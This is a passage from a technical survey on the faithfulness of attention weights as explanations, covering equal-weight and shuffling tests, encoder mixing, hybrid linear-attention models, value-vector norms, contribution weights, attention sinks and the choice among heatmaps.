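Accuracy on SNLI falls by 41.8 points because equal weights remove the second sentence from the classifier's input. In Vashishth and colleagues' basic model for this task, the classifier receives a weighted average of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects that average only through the attention scores. The model can't tell whether "a man is asleep" follows from another sentence without information about both, so its accuracy drops from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent. This is about chance, since SNLI has three labels in about equal numbers. On MultiNLI, which has the same three labels, accuracy drops to 34.5 per cent.

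The experiment shows that the model depended on its attention weights, but the result would have been the same even if the weights had been useless as an explanation. The classifier receives information about the second sentence only through the weights, so training favors encoding the answer in them. The model might highlight the word that contradicts the second sentence. In principle, it could also highlight the first word whenever the sentences conflict and the last word whenever they agree. Equal weights would then still reduce accuracy to chance, even though the highlighted word would be unrelated to the conflict. A fairer test would also give the classifier the second sentence directly, and then compare learned weights with equal ones.

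The translation results are less affected by this problem. With equal weights, the decoder (the part of the model that writes the translation) still receives the average of all the source sentence's hidden states but can't select among them. When trained this way, the Multi30k model scored 20.9 BLEU instead of 31.3, so selecting source words accounted for about a third of its score.

Jain and Wallace's correlations also give little support to the idea that attention explains predictions better on paired texts. With recurrent encoders, the weights on CNN and bAbI, which are indispensable to the model, correlated less with gradients than the nearly superfluous weights on every single-text dataset except 20 Newsgroups. Vashishth and colleagues' claim therefore has to rest on other evidence, though these correlations don't refute it, because a bAbI answer depends on very few words and τ also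 counts the order of all the others.

Part of that evidence was a human evaluation, which mixed 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights for each of IMDb and bAbI. Annotators judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction.

| Task | Weights | Model correct | Top words judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Original | 91% | 84% |
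| IMDb | Shuffled | 84% | 12% |
| bAbI | Original | 98% | 98.5% |
| bAbI | Shuffled | 24% | 22% |

Vashishth and colleagues concluded that attention reflects the model's reasoning on bAbI but not on IMDb, where the model was usually right even with meaningless weights. The annotators' judgements don't support this distinction, because they also approved of 84 per cent of the IMDb heatmaps, which Vashishth and colleagues did not regard as explanations. The annotators' approval of the bAbI heatmaps therefore shows only that those heatmaps look plausible. The drop from 98 to 24 per cent is more informative, but like the SNLI result, it shows only that the model needed the weights.

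Caption generators show a similar kind of agreement. Pandey and colleagues compared a model's attention weights as it wrote an object's name with the box that people had drawn around that object in the photograph. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.43 for the 20 locations with the highest weights and 0.24 for 20 random locations. The model had not been given the boxes, so it had learned to put weight on the right object fairly often, but the comparison doesn't test whether it wrote "dog" because of the highlighted region.

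### The same task with a different encoder

Changing the encoder affects the correlations more than changing the task does. Jain and Wallace trained recurrent models and also models with an averaging encoder, which processes each word's vector without information from the other words. The attention layer then averages these vectors as usual. The table shows the average τ between attention weights and gradients for both encoders, with one value per label where the task has labels.

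| Dataset | Recurrent encoder | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDb | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |

The correlation with leave-one-out rose too, by about 0.375 on average. The averaging models performed about as well as the recurrent ones on the classification tasks. They were much worse at answering questions, so the 0.84 correlation between attention and gradients for bAbI comes from a model that often answers incorrectly.

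These results contradict the argument that gating explains the low correlation between attention weights and gradients in recurrent models. An averaging model for IMDb computes each score from a single hidden state and fixed parameters, so its attention is as much a gate as the recurrent model's, yet its weights have a correlation of 0.65 with gradients.

Jain and Wallace suspected that the trouble lies in how a recurrent encoder mixes words, and the mathematics supports them. Let *z* be the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, and let $x_t$ be one entry in the vector of word *t*. With the attention weights held fixed, as in their experiments, the gradients are:

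$$\text{recurrent: } \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} \qquad\quad \text{averaging: } \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

In an averaging model, a word can affect the output only through its own hidden state, so its gradient contains its attention weight as a factor, which builds in some correlation between the two. In a recurrent model, a word can affect every hidden state, so its gradient depends on all the attention weights.

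Suppose that in the phrase "not good", "not" has an attention weight of 0.2 and "good" has a weight of 0.8. In an averaging model where each hidden state depends only on its own word, at a rate of 1, the gradients are also 0.2 and 0.8. In a recurrent encoder, the hidden state at "good" might instead depend on "not" at a rate of 1 and on "good" at a rate of 0.5, while the state at "not" still depends only on "not", at a rate of 1. The gradient is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.0 for "not" and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "good". The attention heatmap still highlights "good", although the model is more sensitive to "not".

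Mixing also makes hidden states resemble each other. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Mohankumar and colleagues found that the hidden states of ordinary LSTMs often point in similar directions, and that this is why shuffled weights tend to give similar predictions. If two hidden states are (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of (0.99, 0.91). Swapping the weights gives (0.91, 0.99), which is nearly the same. When Mohankumar and colleagues changed the LSTM to make its hidden states less alike, its attention weights correlated well with integrated gradients and fell less on punctuation. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Tutek and Šnajder added a word-level training objective to recurrent models for the same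 purpose.

### From recurrent models to transformers

A transformer mixes tokens in every layer, so the weights of its later layers probably have the same problem. It is hard to compare transformers fairly with recurrent models, partly because the importance measures agree with each other much less on transformers.

Liu and colleagues found that the token with the highest attention weight counted against the answer more often in transformers than in simpler attention models. The difference in tasks could explain much of this gap, because they tested the transformers only on questions about pictures, while most of the simpler models classified text. On the picture questions, the top token counted against the answer about 40 per cent of the time in BUTD, an older model that is not a transformer, and the rate was similar in the transformer LXMERT. Random explanations also did worse in the transformer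 group.

Their depth experiment is cleaner because it kept the task the same. They varied the number of nonlinear layers in recurrent and convolutional classifiers of Yelp reviews and SST sentences. Violations became more frequent with more layers for almost every explanation method they tried, including methods that do not use attention. Depth seems to make models harder to explain in general, so replacing attention with another method might not solve the problem.

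Vashishth and colleagues extended their test to BERT and to a translation transformer by shuffling the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. Their explanation was that the gating argument does not apply to transformers, because each token has its own query.

The large loss from shuffling attention weights is compatible with the finding of Hassid and colleagues that replacing the weights with fixed averages lowered the performance of BERT and similar models by only 8 per cent. Averaging preserves patterns such as giving most of the weight to neighbouring tokens, while shuffling scatters that weight over the whole text. Shuffling can therefore ruin the performance of a model whose weights hardly depend on the content of the input. The loss shows that the transformer needs some pattern in its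 weights, but not that the pattern is specific to the input text.

### Transformers that differ in size, training or seed

Model size made little difference in Hassid and colleagues' experiments. The effect of holding the attention weights constant followed similar trends in the smaller and larger versions of each model, and the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

Depending on which parts are trained, two models with similar scores can compute their attention weights in quite different ways. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) describes a transformer called Frozen-QK, whose query and key matrices keep their random starting values while the rest of the model learns. Its attention weights still vary with the text because the queries and keys are computed from learned hidden states. Frozen-QK predicted text nearly as well as a standard transformer. It could also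 solve a retrieval task by forming an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A second model, MixiT, used random attention weights that did not depend on the text, and it did worse at language modelling. Language modelling therefore seems to benefit from attention weights that respond to the input, but a model can compute such weights without training its query and key matrices.

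Models trained identically except for the random seed still differ, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had seen in recurrent classifiers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style transformer, with 7 to 124 million parameters. They trained 50 copies of each smaller kind and five of the 12-layer kind. For each head in one copy, they found the head in the same layer of another copy with the most similar attention weights on 100 prompts, then averaged this best similarity over all the copies.

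In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least stable in most designs, and stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. The measure may overstate stability because it takes the best match among all heads in a layer. Two heads that both put most of their weight on the first token will score as similar even if they treat the other tokens differently. Training with AdamW, a version of the Adam algorithm that applies weight decay separately, made the heads more stable without noticeably changing how well the models predicted text.

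The residual stream, the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output, differed much less between retrained copies of the model than the attention heads did. This may be how copies with different attention patterns produce similar outputs. Because the heads differ, a researcher who has worked out what a head in a middle layer does in one copy cannot assume that another copy has a matching head.

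Some attention heads' functions recur across copies of a model, but in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of language models released for research. In copies trained from different random seeds, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their layer and position varied considerably. The claim that Pythia models develop such heads therefore carries over to a new copy, but claims about a particular head do not.

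### Models with fewer attention weights

Many recent language models use softmax attention in only a few layers. In the others, they use linear attention or a state-space layer, both of which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. In the simplest form of linear attention, this memory is a matrix *S* that the layer updates at every token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top} \qquad\quad o_t = S_t\,q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (k_i \cdot q_t)\,v_i$$

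One could colour each earlier token by its value of $k_i \cdot q_t$, but these values can be negative and do not sum to 1, so they are not shares of a total. Practical versions also let old contents fade or overwrite them, so what remains of an earlier token depends on everything that came after it.

In the hybrid models Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, a heatmap of softmax attention weights leaves out most of the layers that move information between tokens. Qwen3.5 has three linear-attention layers for each softmax layer, and Granite-4.0-H has four softmax layers out of 40. How much the heatmap misses depends on what the other layers do.

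At first, the non-attention layers in hybrid models seemed to do little of the retrieval. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and accuracy at retrieving facts from the prompt fell to zero. Keeping just 15 per cent of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. That would make attention heatmaps more reliable as explanations of retrieval, at least.

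Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that the linear-attention layers determine what the attention layers look up. They gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer they called the reader put 0.83 of its weight on the correct entry. They then ran a prompt that asked about one word and took the output, at its last position, of the three linear-attention layers just before the reader. When they inserted this output into a prompt that asked about another word, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99 per cent of cases, and the reader's attention moved to the matching entry. The weights correctly showed which entry the reader attended to, but no attention weight shows how the linear-attention layers determined its query.

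When Zeng and colleagues removed the output of those three layers, the reader's weight on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy remained at 100 per cent. Later attention layers compensated, although the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative halved. Removing the corresponding layers reduced accuracy to 13 per cent in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in Granite4.0-1B. A heatmap of the reader can therefore show little weight on the correct entry while the model still answers correctly, and the effect of removing these layers on accuracy varies with model size even within one family.

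In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied questions that require two steps. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, a model has to identify Alice as the owner before it can locate the ball. In four hybrid models, recurrent layers carried the intermediate result ("Alice") to an attention layer, where a few heads used it to look up the place. In Nemotron-H, attention layers accounted for 95 per cent of the step from "Alice" to the answer on one task and 86 per cent on another.

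They then altered the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer so that it contained a different fact. In four of the seven hybrids they tested, this moved the answer towards that fact and multiplied its odds by 1.3 to 2.7. These models can retrieve information at a stage where there are no attention weights to inspect. Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that attention does all the retrieval is therefore too strong for hybrids in general. Their experiment also could not separate looking up a fact from attention's other functions, since switching attention off disables both.

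### Which results carry over to another model?

The effect of mixing should generalize most widely, because it can arise whenever a model passes information between tokens before applying attention. This happens in recurrent encoders, hybrids, and every transformer layer after the first. The size of the effect has to be measured again for each model, so the τ of 0.37 on IMDb can't be used as an estimate for a modern language model.

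Whether a model needs its learned attention weights depends heavily on the task. Equal weights are enough for sorting news articles because the average of all the words identifies the topic. They would not be enough for a model that has to find one dictionary entry among eight. Neither case shows whether the words with the highest weights explain a particular answer.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reviewed the contradictory evaluations and concluded that no guarantee for attention explanations holds across tasks. A developer who wants to rely on attention heatmaps therefore has to test them on the specific model and task. In a hybrid model, which has both attention and recurrent layers, the test must also change the recurrent layers' memory, because changing only the attention weights could miss the source of the answer.

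## Why can a token receive a large weight and contribute little?

A heatmap shows the attention weights but not the value vectors they multiply, so a token can look bright and still contribute little if its value vector is close to zero.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.7 to the first token, whose value vector has a length of 0.1. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) The token adds a vector of length 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the output. A later word, A, has a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 3, so it adds a vector of length 0.6. Word A therefore contributes more than eight times as much as the first token, although the first token looks three and a half times as bright on the heatmap.

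The directions of the vectors matter too. Suppose the remaining weight of 0.1 goes to a word B, whose value has length 4 and points in exactly the opposite direction to A's. B contributes a vector of length 0.4, which cancels two thirds of what A adds. Together they add a vector of length only 0.2 to the output.

### Including the length of the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring both factors in transformers. They wrote a head's output as

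$$y = \sum_j \alpha_j f(x_j) \qquad\quad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token *j*, $W_V$ and $b_V$ turn it into a value, and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix. Their measure of a token's contribution is the length of $\alpha_j f(x_j)$ instead of $\alpha_j$ alone.

Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that BERT puts a great deal of weight on the marker that separates two passages, but that changing these weights hardly affects its predictions. Work by Kobayashi and colleagues helps to explain this. They ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and found that markers and punctuation had large weights but mostly contributed little, because their vectors were short. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the vector tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06.

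The vectors of common words were also shorter than those of rare words. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through their value vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights does not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested word alignment, the task that first made attention look like an explanation. They trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with contributions, compared with 28.4 per cent for fast_align, a standard alignment program. The improvement over weights is modest, since the error rate with weights had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across random seeds.

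These results come from matching the German words to the English word the model had just read. Matching them instead to the word it was about to write gave best error rates of 47.7 and 41.4 per cent. In one example, early layers highlight "ein" while the model is predicting "student", because the previous English word was "a". Someone who took the heatmap as the reason for "student" would be looking at the translation of "a".

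### Including their direction

The length of a vector does not show whether other vectors cancel it. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how much of each token's vector points in the same direction as the output:

$$c_j = \frac{\langle o,\, \alpha_j v_j\rangle}{\|o\|^2} = \alpha_j \cdot \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|} \cdot \cos(o, v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is the token's value after multiplication by the output matrix, *o* is the output, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. Contribution weights sum to 1, as attention weights do, but a token's contribution weight is negative if $v_j$ points against *o*.

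In the example, if the first token's value is at right angles to the other two, the figures are as follows.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value | Length of contribution | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Word A | 0.2 | 3 | 0.60 | 2.67 |
| Word B | 0.1 | 4 | 0.40 | −1.78 |

Word A's contribution weight exceeds 1 because word B cancels part of what A adds.

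Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked tokens by attention weight, by two versions of weight times length, and by the absolute contribution weight, computed against the combined output of all heads in a layer. Then they set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm if the ranking is good.

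On school mathematics problems, contribution weights gave the best results for every model and removal rate, and raw attention weights gave the worst. Adding the direction improved the ranking more than adding the length. The order was much the same on educational web text, except for DeepSeek-7B. Ju and colleagues' objection to removal tests also applies here. The test removes value vectors, so it may favour a measure based on them.

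A contribution weight also describes only the actual output, so it may not reflect how much removing a token would change that output. If word B's value had a length of 6, it would cancel word A exactly. Both words would then have a contribution weight of 0 and the first token would have a contribution weight of 1, but removing word A would still change the output by 0.6.

Cunningham and Cirone report that the first token in LLaMA-3.1-8B received 71 per cent of the attention weight, averaged over heads and layers, but had a contribution weight of only 14 per cent. (They print identical figures for a smaller LLaMA model, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) Leaving the first token out of the heatmap only partly solves the problem, because attention weights alone accounted for just 45 per cent of the variation in contribution weights among the other tokens in the same model. Adding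 length raised this to 58 per cent, and adding direction instead raised it to 83 per cent.

### Attention sinks

The first token in LLaMA is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its content. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, Xiao and colleagues first formally identified sinks in language models. They worked on streaming, where a model processes a very long text and discards the stored keys and values of old tokens to save memory. Performance collapses if the model discards those of the first few tokens, so the researchers kept them.

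Su and colleagues cite a finding that the first token receives the highest weight in 98 per cent of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. In Llama-2-7B, heads in the first two layers mostly attend to recent tokens, while heads in later layers concentrate on the first token. Full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning can also become sinks. In BERT, more than half of a head's attention often goes to markers and punctuation.

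The first token is a convenient sink because most language models let each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every position can use. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) suggest that the first token also becomes a sink because it can attend only to itself, which makes its attention output only its own value. Their experiments suggest that this contributes to the sink whichever word comes first.

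### Why would a head need a sink?

Softmax weights must sum to one even when no token matches the query, and the surplus weight often goes to a single token, called a sink. Su and colleagues report that Softpick, a modified softmax that cuts off low scores, eliminates sinks without making the model less capable. This is good evidence that the normalisation is involved, but it does not explain why the surplus goes to one token rather than spreading evenly.

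Heads may put large weights on sinks because this lets them do almost nothing. The residual connection adds a head's output to the token's vector, so the head leaves that vector unchanged only if its output is close to zero. It can do this by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a tiny value vector. The short vectors of BERT's separators fit this explanation. In vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, patches with high weights also tend to have small value vectors.

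But a head with a strong sink cannot always be removed without harm. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 improved the combined result on two hallucination tests by 1.36 per cent, while removing another with a score of 0.78 worsened it by 3.91 per cent. These heads appear to be among the extremes of a large set, so chance may explain some of the difference, but heads that attend to sinks to a similar degree do not necessarily have similar functions.

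Another account is that sinks reduce over-mixing, in which tokens' hidden states become more and more alike because every layer mixes them strongly. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this account to Barbero and colleagues. Suppose two tokens have the states 0 and 1, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other in every layer. After ten layers they differ by about 0.001. If a sink takes most of the weight, so that each state moves only a hundredth of the way, they still differ by about 0.82.

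Yoo and colleagues also erased the sink pattern by setting the largest entry of the sinks' keys to zero. Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent on one video test and from 54.1 to 48.6 per cent on another. Too much mixing could explain the loss, but so could any other reason the model might rely on its sinks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure whether the hidden states had become more alike.

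Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively suppress information. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value had an average cosine of about −0.2 with the values of later tokens, which had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. If many later tokens each receive a small weight, their contributions add up in a shared direction, and the sink's value cancels part of the sum. Although the first token's value is already small, the model's predictions became steadily worse when Cunningham and Cirone gradually shrank it to zero in layers 2 to 30.

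They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink takes less than all of the weight. They approximate its length by

$$\|o\|^2 \approx \alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

where α is the sink's weight, *s* the length of its value, κ the length of the other values' weighted average, and γ the dot product of that average with the sink's value. With *s* = 0.3, κ = 1 and a cosine of −0.2, γ is −0.06. The output is then shortest at a sink weight of about 0.88, where its length is 0.27, compared with 0.30 when the sink takes everything. Cunningham and Cirone attribute this minimum to the opposing directions. But with the vectors at right angles, the shortest output would still come at a weight below 1, about 0.92. The negative cosines and the shrinking experiment are better evidence for suppression.

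The accounts are partly compatible. A sink that cancels small contributions also helps a head do nothing, and both effects limit mixing. Yoo and colleagues describe the sink's value as a shared bias, a nearly constant vector that many positions add to their output. This fits the suppression account if the vector points against the other values.

This makes it hard to say whether a sink is important. In their main tests, Cunningham and Cirone protected sinks from removal. When they allowed it, ranking by attention weight removed the sinks early and the model collapsed at once. They regard this as an error of attention weights, which rank meaningless tokens highest. But a model that collapses without a token evidently depends on it, so leave-one-out would also rate the token as important. The mistake is to conclude from the weight that the *word* in that position influenced the answer.

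### The link to very large activations

In many transformers, a few entries of a sink's hidden state, called massive activations, are hundreds or thousands of times larger than ordinary entries. Shi and colleagues found that sinks in Qwen3-4B appear one layer after these activations arise.

Before attention, a normalisation step divides each hidden state by the root mean square of its entries. A hidden state of (1000, 1, −1, 2) becomes roughly (2, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004), and (1000, −2, 1, 0) becomes almost the same vector, because dividing by such a large number shrinks the other entries to nearly zero. This keeps the token's key nearly constant, so the model can learn queries that match it and give the token a large weight.

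*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single entry in the input to one feed-forward network controls whether massive activations appear. They appear once that entry is large enough or, in some models, small enough.

Sinks can also exist without massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which weakening the gradients that pass through the values suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the two coincide less reliably in models that combine softmax and linear attention. Massive activations are therefore probably not the only way a sink can form.

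### Models that do not need sinks

If heads use sinks because a softmax gives them no better way to contribute nothing, a model with a better way should have weaker sinks. Gated attention provides one by multiplying the head's output by a gate. In its simplest form, with one number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 for each position *i*, the output is

$$o_i = g_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The model computes the gate from the input. If the gate is 0.01, the head contributes almost nothing, however its attention weights are distributed. Su and colleagues report that gates reduce attention sinks, improve performance, and limit the damage from storing a model's numbers at lower precision. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention.

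GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash use learned biases instead. One form adds a term to the denominator of the softmax. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 11.11. Adding a term of 100 lowers the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. These sum to about 0.1, so the head can have a small output without putting its weight on a sink.

Models with these designs can perform as well or better with far less weight on the first token, which supports the idea that much of that weight is a by-product of the softmax. The results do not rule out the other accounts, since a gate can also limit mixing or suppress unwanted contributions. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that sinks that look alike on a heatmap may result from different computations.

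Removing sinks from a model that has learned to use them can lower its accuracy, as it did for Qwen2.5-Omni. Shi and colleagues obtained a small improvement by only partly weakening the sinks. A model trained with a gate, however, can learn from the start to do without them.

A heatmap with fewer attention sinks looks more informative, but in a gated model a token's contribution depends on its value vector and the gate as well as its weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 contributes almost nothing if the gate is 0.01, and a heatmap of the weights does not show the gate.

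Vision transformers sometimes use registers, extra tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image, to absorb attention that would otherwise go to background patches. This makes the attention map cleaner, but *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* notes that the registers can become sinks themselves.

### Image tokens that draw attention whatever the question

Vision-language models turn an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with a question. Developers often treat the attention on these tokens as a record of which parts of the image the model used. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) examined ten such models from four families on V\*, a test with questions about small details in large photographs. The test marks the object each question is about with a box. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside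 the box and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention on the image were split equally among its tokens.

In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four sinks per image, which together received 66 per cent. The language model seems to affect this share more than the vision encoder, the part that processes the image. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks received 2 per cent of the image attention in the first and 24 per cent in the second.

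The sinks' keys pointed in almost the same direction as the key of the main sink in the text. To test whether this caused the high weights, Zhang and colleagues removed that direction from the keys in four models. The sinks' share of the image attention dropped to zero, whereas removing a random direction had no effect. When eight random image tokens were given the text sink's key, they received 91 to 97 per cent of the image attention. A token can therefore receive a high weight for reasons unrelated to its content or its position in the photograph.

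They then made a gentler change, moving only the sink component of each key to the typical level for that image. The table shows the results for the four models that have strong sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole input. Before the change, the image token with the largest weight was almost never on the object in question.

| Model | Sinks' original share of image attention | Text sink's share of the question's attention, before and after | Top image token on the object afterwards |
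|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 57% → 67% | 47% of images |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73% | 54% → 68% | 41% of images |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 44% → 65% | 72% of images |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 40% → 51% | 16% of images |

The attention went back to the text sink rather than to the object, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. The change was small because the image sinks had small value vectors. In the layers where these sinks were strongest, they held 29 to 77 per cent of the image attention but supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the length of the attention output.

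Cleaning the heatmap makes it a better guide to the object's location, but a bright object on the cleaned map is weak evidence that the attention on it produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues, who conclude that the cleaned map again records where the model looks, cropped the brightest region and gave the crop back to the model. Crops from Qwen3-VL-8B's original heatmap missed the object in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent after cleaning. But when they also forced the freed attention onto the image, the attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times and accuracy did not change.

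Gemma-4 is an exception. Most of its layers attend only to a limited span of recent tokens. The text sink is often outside that span, so image tokens take its place. These image tokens have value vectors of ordinary size and dominate the output of these layers. Changing their keys altered Gemma-4's predictions much more than those of the other models.

Luo and colleagues found image sinks with useful content in LLaVA-7B, an older vision-language model. They looked for tokens with unusually long vectors in the vision encoder, typically three to five per image. Each received 1.13 per cent of the attention, compared with 0.15 per cent for an ordinary image token. When they had the language model turn individual image tokens into words, the sinks from cat photographs yielded many words related to cats, far more than ordinary tokens did.

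They then tested the model on 600 questions from several benchmarks, giving it either only the sinks or only the other image tokens. The sinks alone worked well for questions about the whole scene in simple images. For questions about details in complex images, the model did better without them.

The two papers largely describe different tokens. Luo and colleagues' sinks received about seven times the attention of an ordinary token, far below the hundredfold share that Zhang and colleagues required. Massive activations are not enough to identify which kind a token is. Yoo and colleagues found that one common test based on them classified most tokens in the deeper layers of Qwen2.5-Omni as sinks, including the tokens showing a helicopter that the question asked about.

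In Qwen3-VL, a bright patch of empty background on the heatmap probably contributes little to the output. In LLaVA, the patch's hidden state may contain a summary of the whole picture, so the patch matters but its location is misleading. Measuring the length and direction of the patch's value vector can show that it contributes little, but recognising a summary requires finding out what the hidden state contains.

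## What is lost between one head's weights and the model's answer?

A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes 1,024 tables of attention weights for every text. If each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a text of 1,000 tokens has 500,500 weights per table and about 512 million in total. Nobody can inspect them all, so a heatmap for such a model shows either one head someone picked or an average over many. Even if the heatmap is right about one head, other heads and later layers act on that head's output before the model gives an answer.

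### Which heatmap?

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, counted the ways to turn the attention weights of text classifiers such as BERT into a heatmap. One can average the heads of a layer, multiply their weights together, or pick one head, and then combine the layers in the same ways. This leaves a single table, which has to be reduced to one number per token. BERT classifies each text from the final hidden state of a marker at its start, so one can take the weights that this marker gives to each token. One can also take the weights that each token gives to the marker, or the average or maximum weight that each token receives. With *H* heads per layer and *M* layers, there are (2 + *H*) × (2 + *M*) × 4 possible heatmaps. BERT's 12 layers of 12 heads give 784, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads would give 4,624.

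Mylonas and colleagues compute all of them for each text and keep the most faithful one. To measure faithfulness, they replace each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and record how far the probability of the predicted label drops. For attention weights, which are all positive, the score is

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \frac{f(x) - f(x^{(-i)})}{r_i}$$

where *S* is the number of tokens, $f(x)$ the original probability, $f(x^{(-i)})$ the probability without token *i*, and $r_i$ the token's rank in the heatmap. If three tokens cause drops of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, a heatmap that ranks them in this order scores (0.6 + 0.15 + 0)/3 = 0.25. One that ranks them in the opposite order scores 0.12.

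The table shows BERT's average scores on four of the datasets. The usual heatmap averages the weights from the marker across all heads and layers.

| Texts | Usual heatmap | Best heatmap for each text | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.455 | 0.528 | 0.487 |
| Film reviews | 0.132 | 0.242 | 0.062 |
| Notes on brain scans | 0.063 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| Natural language inference | 0.246 | 0.636 | 0.277 |

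The selected heatmaps have an unfair advantage because the method chose each one for its score on this same test. The test also has the bias that Ju and colleagues described, since leave-one-out with the same replacement marker would get the highest possible score. In effect, the method computes leave-one-out scores for every token to find the attention heatmap closest to them. This took 132 seconds on average for a film review, compared with 0.009 seconds for the usual heatmap.

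The experiment is better evidence of how much the choice matters. For some datasets, people had marked the words that justified the label, and Mylonas and colleagues checked which heatmap best matched these marks for each text. Averaging over layers gave the best match in 36 per cent of cases, and averaging over heads in 27 per cent. In most other cases, a single layer or head matched better, but which one varied between texts. This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness, but it shows that no single method produces the most convincing heatmap every time. A developer who tries several heatmaps and presents the one that makes most sense has selected it for plausibility.

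### When a position no longer stands for its word

In the first layer of a transformer, the hidden state at "key" contains little besides the word "key" and its position. Each later layer mixes in more information from other positions, so the weights become a poorer guide to individual words.

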